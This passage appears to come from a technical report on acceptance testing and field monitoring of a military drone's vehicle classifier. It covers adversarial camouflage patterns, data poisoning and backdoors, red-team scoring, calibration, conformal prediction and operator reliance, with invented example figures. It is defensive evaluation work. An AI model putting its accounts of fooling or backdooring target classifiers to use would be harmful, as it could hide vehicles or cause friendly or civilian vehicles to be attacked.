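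Adhikari and colleagues did not test printed patterns, but expected them to have a similar effect. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patterns on real cars. They filmed a street from 40 metres up a building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how much the patterns reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present, calculated with slightly different formulas for digital and printed patterns.

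| Place and pattern | Random, digital | Optimised, digital | Optimised, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, on the ground around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the street, the roof pattern worked about as well in print as on the screen. The ground pattern outperformed it on the screen but did worse in print. Testers therefore cannot rely on digital tests to decide which patterns are most dangerous.

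The experiment favoured the attacker because the researchers assumed complete knowledge of the detector and designed the patterns using images of the same two places. They tested only three cars, so the thousands of video frames provide little evidence about other vehicles. A lower confidence score also does not necessarily mean that the detector missed the car, because the score may still be above the threshold for reporting it.

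*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that digital patterns cut a car detector's mean average precision from 56.2 to between 6.0 and 10.9, while random patterns cut it to between 20.0 and 39.7. Its figures for printed patterns match those of Du and colleagues, so the two papers count as one field trial.

One argument against worrying about adversarial patterns is that they are conspicuous. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained one detector to find vehicles in drone images and another to find the patterns. He scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The vehicle detector averaged 0.55 on ordinary images and 0.38 when patterns covered the vehicles. The pattern detector averaged 0.68, so the patterns were easier to find than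 uncovered vehicles.

But the pattern detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patterns, perhaps because all its training patterns were in colour. An enemy would look for such exceptions. All these tests were digital. Detecting a pattern also shows only that something may be hidden, not whose vehicle it is.

More recent physical tests are still small. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers projected patterns onto model vehicles 180 millimetres long. The detector missed every one, but the paper acknowledges having too few images for a reliable average precision. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars for its real-world tests. It designed the patterns against one detector and tried them on others, as an enemy without a copy of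 the target software might have to do. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) limits its patterns to a fixed set of colours, making them closer to ordinary camouflage, but explicitly makes no claim of "physical stealth".

None of these experiments used a printed pattern on a real military vehicle, but they give good reason to test for such attacks, especially if the enemy may have captured a drone carrying the software. If time is short, testers should start with nets, branches and decoys, which any army can use without knowing anything about the software.

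### When a friendly or civilian vehicle looks like an enemy tank

Most of this research measures how well a vehicle can hide. An army worried about fratricide faces more danger from an alteration that makes the classifier report an enemy tank where there is none. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries Who Try to ‘Trick’* reports that Matt Turek, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said a well-placed sticker could make targeting software mistake a friendly bus for an enemy tank. He offered this as an illustration, not a test result.

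Researchers have known for years that detectors and classifiers can be deceived. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) distinguishes "disappearance" attacks, which hide an object, from "creation" attacks, which make a detector report one that is not there. Adhikari and colleagues cite work by Aurdal and co-authors, whose patterns made a classifier label a military ship as civilian. Van Etten left for future work whether a pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full car park. None of this work shows how often someone could make a system report a CV90 to its operator as a T-72.

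An enemy who wanted the classifier to mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy tank would usually have to get a pattern onto or near the vehicle, which is difficult. People probably cause the same error more often by accident. A friendly crew may fit a cage like the enemy's, or a farmer may bolt steel plates to a tractor as protection against mines. Suppose a friendly company puts new nets on its vehicles, and the classifier's false nomination rate for them rises to 10 per cent. In 100 missions, with three friendly vehicles per mission, it would falsely nominate 30, when the commander's limit is one.

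Attempts to counter camouflage can increase the risk that the classifier misidentifies friendly or civilian vehicles as enemy tanks. This can happen if developers lower the threshold to catch more hidden tanks, or add nets only to the enemy tanks in the training images. Every test of such a change should therefore measure false nominations of friendly and civilian vehicles as well as missed tanks.

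### Tampering with training data

An enemy can also attack a classifier before anyone uses it, by planting false examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning may lower accuracy in general, or create a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when an image contains a particular mark.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors. If none of the 898 friendly vehicles in an acceptance test carries the mark that triggers the backdoor, the classifier can pass as easily as one without a backdoor. Withholding the test images from the developers does not help, because the fault is in the training data.

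The risk is greater when an army builds on a commercial model trained on public images. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* reports a warning from three authors at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that attackers can ensure that malicious examples enter datasets collected from the web. Testers can ask for the source of every training image, recheck a random sample of labels and compare the classifier with one trained only on the army's own pictures. These checks may reveal tampering but cannot rule it out.

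### What GARD and SABER measure

A red team is a group that plays the enemy in a test. Two DARPA programmes have developed ways to do this for AI.

DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific, known attacks (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* also criticises simple measures of robustness that may have little to do with security, and calls for scenario-based tests. The programme's software includes Armory, which DARPA released publicly (DARPA, 2021). Armory lets evaluators run the same attack against several defences, then check whether the results hold in a different scenario.

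Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to test whole systems in the settings where armed forces will use them. Its red team may combine physical changes, adversarial patterns, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. Its manager set out the plan in Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. One exercise is on a ground vehicle that drives itself and the other on an autonomous drone. Each lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The score for the red team is

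$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. Suppose all three weights are equal and the ground vehicle normally averages 20 km/h.

| Invented attack | Speed under attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
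| Slow and expensive | 5 km/h | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Quick and cheap | 12 km/h | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

The cheap attack scores twice as high although it does less damage. That is reasonable, because an enemy could repeat it often, but a commander also needs the separate figures. The score also measures the red team's performance rather than the vehicle's safety. Bastian plans for $R$ to rise 40 per cent above its baseline by the fourth experiment, which could happen without any change to the vehicle. To compare two classifiers, testers would have to use the same attacks on both.

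### A red-team test for the October drone

A red-team test of a vehicle classifier needs rules on what the team knows and how much it may spend. It also needs at least two measures of success, one for missed enemy tanks and one for friendly vehicles wrongly nominated as targets. The team uses the same methods on both sides' vehicles. All the results below are invented, and a full test would add a column for civilian vehicles.

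| Attacker | Knowledge | Budget | Enemy tanks nominated | Friendly vehicles falsely nominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 0.2% |
| Tank crew | None | One hour; branches and mud | 70% | 1% |
| Army workshop | Which tanks earlier drones missed | One week; nets and cages | 45% | 3% |
| Laboratory | Full copy of the software | Three months; printed patterns | 10% | 15% |

An hour's work with branches and mud is enough to raise the friendly rate to three times its limit of 0.33 per cent. Friendly crews might alter their vehicles in the same way to hide from enemy drones. The commander would have to forbid such changes in the sector or exclude altered friendly vehicles from the claim. The laboratory's results matter most if the enemy could obtain the software.

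The team should first search for the alterations that most harm the classifier's performance, then measure their effects on new encounters, because when many alterations are tried, a few will look harmful by chance. The usual confidence bounds then apply to each retested alteration individually.

Such a bound does not cover attacks the team did not think of. A red team that finds nothing may have been unskilled or short of time. The test conditions may also be unrealistic. DARPA's *SABER* notes that researchers usually test attacks under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. A pattern that works in a car park may fail in dust and rain, but an enemy with months to experiment may find a more effective one.

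If developers retrain the classifier on the red team's examples, a different team should attack the new version without knowing which alterations the developers used.

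## Checking the classifier on the day of use

An acceptance test covers only the conditions in the claim, so a classifier that passed every test may still be unfit for use on a given day. Before each mission, somebody has to check whether that day's conditions lie inside the operating envelope.

### Going through the envelope

The simplest check is to go through the claim line by line. The entries for 20 October are invented.

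| Item | What the claim allows | 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Season | 1 to 31 October; stubble, ploughed land or pasture | Within the claim |
| Weather | Visibility of 5 km or more; no rain, fog or snow | Clear, with rain forecast from 15:00 |
| Light | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon | From 08:00 to 16:00 |
| Range | 500 to 1,500 m, from a height of 300 m | Within the claim on the planned route |
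| Sensor and software | The tested camera at one zoom setting; version 1.0 | Lens clean, test chart sharp, version correct |
| Vehicles present | No friendly T-72s or T-90s; no untested additions to friendly vehicles | A friendly company put overhead cages on its CV90s yesterday |

Five of the six items are in order, but the claim can't be relied on for this company, because the classifier might nominate every one of its caged CV90s. The commander should therefore stop using nominations wherever the company may be, at least until testers have filmed the cages. The rain is easier to deal with, because the drone can land before 15:00. If nobody knows the answer to an item, it should count as a failure.

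A classifier can be less accurate in a condition that lies between two tested ones if that condition is too far from both. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, networks trained on radar images from depression angles of 15 and 60 degrees scored about 73 per cent on new images from those angles, but 58 per cent at 30 degrees and 57 per cent at 45. The person checking should compare today's angle and distance with the nearest tested values, as well as with the ends of the permitted range.

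Conditions also change during a flight. The drone's instruments record its position, height and zoom, so software can withhold nominations whenever the drone drifts over a village. The Department of Defense describes a broader arrangement called runtime assurance. A decision module checks in real time whether the machine-learning model is reliable enough for the current input and, if it isn't, switches to a less capable but more dependable alternative. For the October drone, the alternative is an operator who searches the video unaided.

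The module needs its own tests, which have to show that it recognises when the classifier is unreliable, that it switches in time, and that the alternative works. If the alternative is a manual search, an operator who has spent two hours waiting for nominations may be slow to start.

### Calibration

Conditions can differ from the tested ones in ways that no checklist includes. The classifier's own scores are useful as a warning of this only if they are calibrated, so that classifications scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The rule of nominating only above a probability of $k/(k+1)$ also needs calibrated scores.

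To check calibration, testers sort labelled vehicles into bins by the score of the reported class, then compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct reports. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts the points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of vehicles in each bin. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ vehicles, with average score $s_b$ and share correct $a_b$, then

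$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - s_b|$$

The table shows an invented test of 1,000 vehicles, and what might happen after the first snow if the scores stayed the same.

| Score | Vehicles | Average score | Correct in October | Correct in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 55% | 40% |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 92% | 65% |

In October the ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.06. In snow it is 0.30. The average score is 0.90 in both cases, so an operator watching the scores would not notice the increase in error.

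A low ECE is also weak evidence of a good classifier. On the drone's typical mission, 95 vehicles in 100 are civilian, so a program that labelled everything "civilian vehicle" with a score of 0.95 would have an ECE of zero. Because the ECE is an average, it can also stay low despite dangerous errors. Labelling every friendly vehicle an enemy tank with a score of 0.9 would add at most 0.027 to the ECE, because only 3 vehicles in 100 are friendly.

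Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide the raw class values $z_k$ by a number $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

They choose the $T$ that best fits the scores to a set of labelled images. With $T = 2$, the raw values 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 instead of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The top class stays the same, but fewer vehicles will pass a fixed threshold.

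Scaling does not always help. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a study of drone-detection software, scaling slightly raised the ECE, from 0.051 to 0.058, and cut the number of detections above a fixed minimum score from 102,801 to 41,000. Developers who rescale the scores therefore have to set the nomination threshold again, and testers have to repeat the acceptance test.

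Temperature scaling corrects the overconfidence found in the images used to choose $T$. In the invented test, it would ideally lower the top bin's scores from 0.97 to about 0.92, but in snow those scores should be 0.65. Developers cannot find that figure without labelled images of snow.

Experiments confirm that calibration often gets worse in new conditions. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and co-authors in which several popular methods of estimating a network's uncertainty became much less reliable after a distribution shift. The Air Force missile program that was right about a quarter of the time at 90 per cent confidence seems to be an extreme case. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors for self-driving cars and found that the effect varied: the YOLO family kept a low calibration error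 in bad weather, while DETR, which has a different design, had the largest error.

Good calibration would not restore the lost accuracy either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

### Abstention

A classifier that abstains when its best score is low makes fewer errors but names fewer vehicles. Its coverage is the share of vehicles that it names. The calibration example gives these results:

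| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Errors among named vehicles, October | Errors among named vehicles, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 12.9% | 38.3% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 8.0% | 35.0% |

In October, leaving the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of vehicles unclassified halves the error rate. In snow, it cuts the error rate by only about a seventh, because most of the errors have high scores.

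Abstention also discards many correct answers. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) tested a classifier that identifies the contents of virus particles. It made 52 errors in 310 cases, and recalibration alone removed only one. When the classifier answered only the 203 clearest cases, its error rate fell from 16.8 to 6.9 per cent. It would have classified about 70 of the other 107 cases correctly.

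If the drone reports an enemy tank as "unknown" and nobody looks at the report, the tank is missed. Operators should therefore see these reports, marked differently from nominations. Testers should include abstentions in the total when they calculate the false nomination rate, because the 0.33 per cent limit is a share of all friendly vehicles encountered. They should also report abstentions by class, because a classifier can be safe but still useless if it abstains on nearly every enemy tank.

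### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the cut-off for such doubtful cases. The software reports a set of possible classes instead of one, and the set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true class at a rate chosen in advance. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains that the technique can be built on any method of prediction.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) describes the widely used "split" version. For the drone, it could work as follows:

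1. Testers take $n$ labelled vehicles that developers did not use in training. For each one they calculate a misfit, which is 1 minus the score of the true class.
2. They sort the misfits from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off, where $\alpha$ is the share of sets allowed to miss the true class.
3. For each new vehicle, the software reports every class whose misfit is no higher than the cut-off.

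With 99 vehicles and $\alpha$ = 10 per cent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest misfit. If the cut-off is 0.80, the set includes every class that scores at least 0.20. A vehicle that scores 0.66 for enemy tank, 0.24 for friendly armour and 0.10 for civilian vehicle gets the set "enemy tank or friendly armour". A cautious rule would be to nominate a vehicle only when "enemy tank" is alone in its set.

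The true class is in the set with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. The guarantee requires the labelled vehicles and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This is true if all of them are random draws from the same population, but not if the labelled vehicles stood in dry stubble and the new one stands in snow.

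*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the prediction sets contained the correct class at the guaranteed rate on familiar images, but not when the images came from a different setting or the mix of classes changed. A harvest day that puts more farm vehicles on the road could therefore break the guarantee, even if the vehicles look the same as before.

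The guarantee is also an average over all vehicles. Because only 3 in 100 are friendly, the sets could leave out "friendly armour" for every friendly vehicle and still be right 90 per cent of the time. Testers can avoid this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, show how to do so with labelled examples from the new setting. If $K$ is the number of classes and $\delta$ the accepted risk that any cut-off is wrong, their method needs at least

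$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

examples of each class. For three classes, a 5 per cent risk and the October limit of 1 in 300, that is 1,434 vehicles per class. With fewer friendly vehicles, the method puts "friendly armour" in every set. The guarantee still holds, but under the cautious rule the drone would never nominate anything.

Other versions adjust the cut-off as results come in. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), one of these works under any shift, but it guarantees only the average error rate over the whole stream of cases. A long run of correctly labelled tractors could therefore offset a run of errors on CV90s. Such methods also need a steady supply of true labels, which an operator does not have over enemy territory.

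Conformal prediction can be dangerously misleading when the software has to name a single class. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that it can then return very high confidence for an unfamiliar input. With a suitable measure of misfit, a strange vehicle fits every class badly, so the set of possible classes shrinks to one or none. An empty set is a useful warning that the vehicle is unfamiliar, but a set with one class looks like a certain identification.

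### Detecting unfamiliar images

Other methods look directly for images unlike those used in training. A common one uses the list of numbers that a network produces just before its class scores. The software measures the distance from each new image's list to the nearest list in a reference set, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a cut-off. Developers might set the cut-off so that the software flags 1 per cent of familiar images.

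Such flags can reveal a change in conditions within one mission. If the software flags 1 per cent of familiar vehicles at random, the chance of five or more flags in 100 encounters with such vehicles is about 0.3 per cent. Five flags are therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, though they do not show that the classifier has become less accurate.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested whether flags predict accuracy. The researchers, mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on synthetic radar images of ten vehicle types with heavy random noise added, then showed the networks other images. The ranges are for the four networks they studied most closely.

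| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, similar elevation angle to training | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, elevation angle of about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The method flagged clean synthetic images more often than measured ones, although the networks identified the synthetic images more accurately. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate, but that set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so its results are less certain. Rainey and colleagues conclude that flags are not a good substitute for measuring accuracy. The flags were still somewhat informative about individual images. On measured images from similar angles, one network correctly identified 76 per cent of unflagged images and 52 per cent of flagged ones.

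Unfamiliar vehicles are hardest to detect as unfamiliar when they resemble those the classifier was trained on. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained classifiers on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and found the other three harder to detect as unfamiliar than images less similar to the training types. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) trained on five types and found the highest class score unreliable for detecting the rest. It also warns that a method that detects one set of unknown vehicles may fail on another.

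A high confidence score offers little protection against mistaking an unfamiliar vehicle for a known type. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a classifier on photographs of bird species missing from its training data. The classifier accepted 16 per cent of these photographs as species it knew, but 44 per cent of those that scored 0.9 or more. A new model of friendly vehicle that resembles a T-72 could be mistaken for one in the same way.

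Tools that detect a shift across a whole batch of images also differ in speed, which matters on a small drone. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three open-source tools and finds trade-offs between how well they detect shifts and how quickly they respond.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence. Developers choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old test images scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. The share of new images scoring below the same threshold is the predicted error rate. For example, if the classifier was wrong on 16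 per cent of the old images, and 16 per cent of all the old images scored below 0.75, the threshold is 0.75. If 30 per cent of today's images score below 0.75, the predicted error rate is 30 per cent. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Unlabelled images show how often each kind of image occurs, but not which vehicle is in each one. To estimate accuracy, one must assume something about how the link between images and labels has changed.

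An invented example shows the difficulty. In an old test of 1,000 vehicles, 100 were enemy tanks. The classifier nominated 90 of the tanks and 90 of the other vehicles. Today it nominates 340 vehicles out of 1,000. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Correct nominations | False nominations |
|---|---|---|
| More enemy tanks have arrived, and error rates are unchanged | 270 | 70 |
| Tank-like images are more common, and half still show tanks | 170 | 170 |
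| The number of tanks is unchanged, but more tractors look like tanks | 90 | 250 |

Filming another million unlabelled vehicles would measure the nomination rate more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), label-free methods commonly assume that the probability that a given image shows a tank has not changed, which is true in the second row. If the third explanation is true, a method that makes this assumption would miss 80 false nominations.

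When their assumptions hold, such methods can detect large drops in accuracy. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) combines 12 measures of a network's output to estimate the chance that each answer is right. It compares the average estimate for new images with the average for old test images, and reports "suitable" only if the data show that accuracy has not fallen by more than an agreed margin. On satellite images of land use, the filter never reported "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. This result comes from nearly 29,000 experiments, but they are far from independent because they reuse the same 46 batches of images and three trained networks.

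Even the 3-point figure is too coarse for the October drone, whose limit for friendly vehicles is a third of a point. The filter also measures overall accuracy rather than false nominations. Pouget and colleagues say the filter covers only changes in the images, assumes nobody is trying to deceive it, and does not address safety-critical uses where individual errors matter. They suggest that developers periodically collect a small labelled sample from the place of use.

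*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates from its better method were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That margin is 30 times the October limit.

### A check on 60 local vehicles

A small labelled sample avoids these assumptions because somebody knows what each vehicle is. Suppose the October drone films 60 different friendly armoured vehicles in the sector this morning. If the classifier nominates none of them, the 95 per cent upper bound on its false nomination rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/60}$, or 4.9 per cent, which is almost 15 times the 0.33 per cent limit.

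The check is much better at revealing a collapse. If the true false-nomination rate is $f$, the chance of at least one false nomination is $1-(1-f)^{60}$.

| True false nomination rate | Chance that the check reveals it |
|---|---|
| 0.33% | 18% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 99.8% |

The check will almost certainly reveal an error rate that snow or a faulty camera has pushed to 10 per cent, but it will probably miss one that has tripled to 1 per cent. An error-free check that morning therefore doesn't prove that the classifier meets the 0.33 per cent criterion. Evidence for that still has to come from the acceptance test and the checklist.

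If the classifier nominates one of the 60, the operator should stop using nominations until somebody finds out why. One error does not prove that performance has changed, because a classifier exactly at the limit would make at least one on 18 per cent of mornings, though it would make two on only about 2 per cent.

The test vehicles have to be where the drone will encounter them. Testing on sixty CV90s on the tarmac at headquarters would reveal little about how well the classifier recognises CV90s in a ploughed field. Each pass also has to be over a different vehicle. If the drone makes five passes over each of 12 vehicles, and results for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 passes are equivalent to only about 20 independent encounters, and the bound rises to about 14 per cent.

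A check using only friendly vehicles can also miss a classifier that has stopped working. If mud covers the lens and the classifier labels everything "unknown", it will pass because it makes no false nominations. Testers should check that it still labels most of the vehicles correctly, and include a captured T-72 if they have one.

### Monitoring during the campaign

Mission results should provide better evidence, but people learn the true identity of only some vehicles. They are most likely to inspect a vehicle after an attack, and have little reason to go back to one that the operator rejected after the classifier nominated it, or one that the classifier ignored. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) explains that leaving out cases with unknown labels generally biases an accuracy estimate, unless the labels are missing completely at random.

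The original October classifier shows how large this bias can be. Suppose operators approve every correct nomination and reject nine in ten false ones, and investigators later identify every vehicle attacked.

| Over 100 missions | All nominations | Attacked and later identified |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks | 190 | 190 |
| Friendly vehicles | 6 | 0.6 |
| Civilian vehicles | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| Share correct | 78% | 97% |

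If both false nomination rates doubled, the true share of correct nominations would fall to 64 per cent, but the share in the investigators' record would fall only to 95 per cent. The ten enemy tanks that the classifier missed would not appear in that record. The bias gets worse if investigators who cannot identify a burnt wreck copy "enemy tank" from the nomination.

Analysts can avoid this problem by using friendly vehicles, whose own position reports identify them whether or not the classifier nominated them. The reports may arrive too late to prevent an attack, but analysts can match them to the drone's video afterwards. They would need 898 encounters with no false nominations to support the limit. At three encounters per mission, that takes about 300 missions. At ten missions a day, the drone would need almost all of October, and many of those encounters would be with the same vehicles.

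To check how the classifier handles civilian vehicles and whether it misses tanks, analysts can use closer images or other sources to identify the vehicles in a random sample of encounters. The sample should include vehicles that the classifier did not nominate. Only about one in 1,000 of those is a tank, so a simple random sample will rarely contain a missed tank. Checking 20 a day for the whole month would more likely than not find none. Analysts can improve their chances by sampling more heavily from vehicles that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They can also look for missed tanks among those that other sensors found in places the drone had filmed.

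Daily totals of nominations, abstentions and flags can reveal a sudden change, but repeated checks produce false alarms. A check with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each day has an 80 per cent chance of at least one during October. Lowering the daily chance to 0.1 per cent reduces this to 3 per cent, but the check will take longer to detect a gradual decline.

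## Testing the classifier together with its operator

The October drone's classifier only nominates vehicles, and an operator decides what to do about each one. The risk to a friendly crew is the chance that the classifier nominates its vehicle and the operator then attacks it. A test of the software alone does not measure this risk, which also depends on how carefully the operator checks each nomination.

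### The combined error rate

Let $f$ be the share of friendly vehicles that the classifier falsely nominates and $a$ the share of those nominations that the operator approves. The share of friendly vehicles attacked is $f \times a$. If the classifier falsely nominates 2 per cent of friendly vehicles and the operator catches 90 per cent of those errors, 0.2 per cent of friendly vehicles are attacked. If the operator defers to the software and catches only half, the share rises to 1 per cent, three times the October limit of 0.33 per cent.

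The comparison is generous, because 0.33 per cent is the limit for nominations that nobody has checked yet. The limit for attacks is ten times lower. The commander tolerates one wrongful attack on a friendly vehicle in 1,000 missions, during which the drone encounters 3,000 friendly vehicles, so the classifier and operator together may wrongly attack only 0.033 per cent of them.

| Classifier's false nomination rate | Errors the operator catches | Friendly vehicles attacked | Wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions |
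|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 6 |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 30 |
| 0.33% | 90% | 0.033% | 1 |
| 0.33% | 50% | 0.17% | 5 |

The last two rows describe the same classifier, and it meets its limit in both. But it leads to five times as many wrongful attacks with a deferential operator.

Operators can also pick out a friendly vehicle that the software left alone. If they do this to a share $u$ of such vehicles, the combined rate is

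$$f_{\text{pair}} = f\,a + (1-f)\,u$$

A $u$ of 0.1 per cent adds three wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions. The commander can remove this term by forbidding attacks on vehicles the classifier has not nominated, but the pair will then miss every tank the classifier misses.

### How well soldiers identify vehicles without help

The figure of 90 per cent is invented, and experiments with soldiers suggest that it may be hard to reach. In *CVIPlus*, Dyer and O'Kane tested a US Army program that taught soldiers to name vehicles in real thermal images. They ran three experiments, with 24, 35 and 67 soldiers. The largest used three American vehicles (the M1 tank, the M2 infantry fighting vehicle and the wheeled LAV) and three of Soviet design (the T-72, BMP and BTR).

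| Stage of the largest experiment | Images | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First exercise | Near | 78% |
| First exercise | Far | 65% |
| First exercise | From the side | 83% |
| First exercise | From the front or rear | 60% |
| After training, at an oblique angle | Near | 85% |
| After training, at an oblique angle | Far | 71% |
| After training, at an oblique angle | Far, BMP only | 53% |

The soldiers tested after training had practised at the other distance, so their figures show how well the skill transfers between distances. Some mistakes persisted after long practice. In the first exercise, the soldiers confused the T-72 with the M1 from the front and rear, which in battle could lead them to fire on an American tank.

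Across the three experiments, training raised scores on thermal images by an average of 34 per cent for the vehicles it covered and 6 per cent for the rest. An operator who has practised on T-72s and Leopards may therefore be little better than before at recognising a CV90. *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training* (O'Kane and O'Connor, 1998) also found, in an experiment with 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, that such software teaches thermal signatures effectively.

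These percentages count naming a BMP as a T-72 as an error, even though both might be enemy vehicles, so they are not false nomination rates. The soldiers also found the American models much easier to tell apart than the others. The researchers used still images, taken from 400 metres and degraded to imitate longer distances. A drone operator with colour video has more information but less time. In the first exercise, which had no time limit, soldiers took an average of 32 seconds over each far image.

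The results matter for the combined rate because soldiers and software tend to have trouble with the same images, such as distant vehicles and unfamiliar angles. Multiplying the classifier's error rate by the operator's assumes that the two err independently. Suppose an operator recognises 97 per cent of friendly vehicles from the side and 60 per cent from the front, and that nine in ten friendly vehicles appear from the side. The operator's overall rate is 93 per cent, so a tester who assumed independence would expect 2% × 7%, or about 0.13 per cent, to slip through. But if four in five of the classifier's false nominations are of vehicles seen from the front, the operator catches only

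$$0.2 \times 97\% + 0.8 \times 60\% \approx 67\%$$

of them, and 0.65 per cent slip through, about five times as many. Testers therefore have to measure how often operators catch the classifier's own errors.

### Whether people rely on an aid too much or too little

Psychologists call relying too much on an imperfect aid misuse, and ignoring it when it would help disuse. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and co-authors showed students photographs of terrain, some containing a camouflaged soldier, along with an automated aid's verdict. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless someone had explained why it might err. The explanation restored their trust whether or not the aid was reliable.

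Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a different aid, a device on a soldier's rifle that sends a laser query to a transponder on the target's helmet. A correct reply means "friend". No reply is ambiguous, because the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. In a simulation, participants had to decide whether to fire, based on what they saw and what the aid indicated. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the experiments for Canada's defence research agency.

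How much caution is right depends on how many of the silent targets are enemies. If $p$ is that share and firing on a friend is $k$ times as bad as sparing an enemy, a soldier should fire only if what he sees is more than

$$\beta^* = k \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If 80 per cent of silent targets are enemies, $\beta^*$ is a quarter of $k$. If half are, it equals $k$, so the soldier should demand four times as much evidence. The researchers worked out each participant's actual threshold from how often he fired on enemies and on friends, then compared it with the ideal one. A lower threshold than the ideal meant too much reliance on the aid's silence, and a higher one too little.

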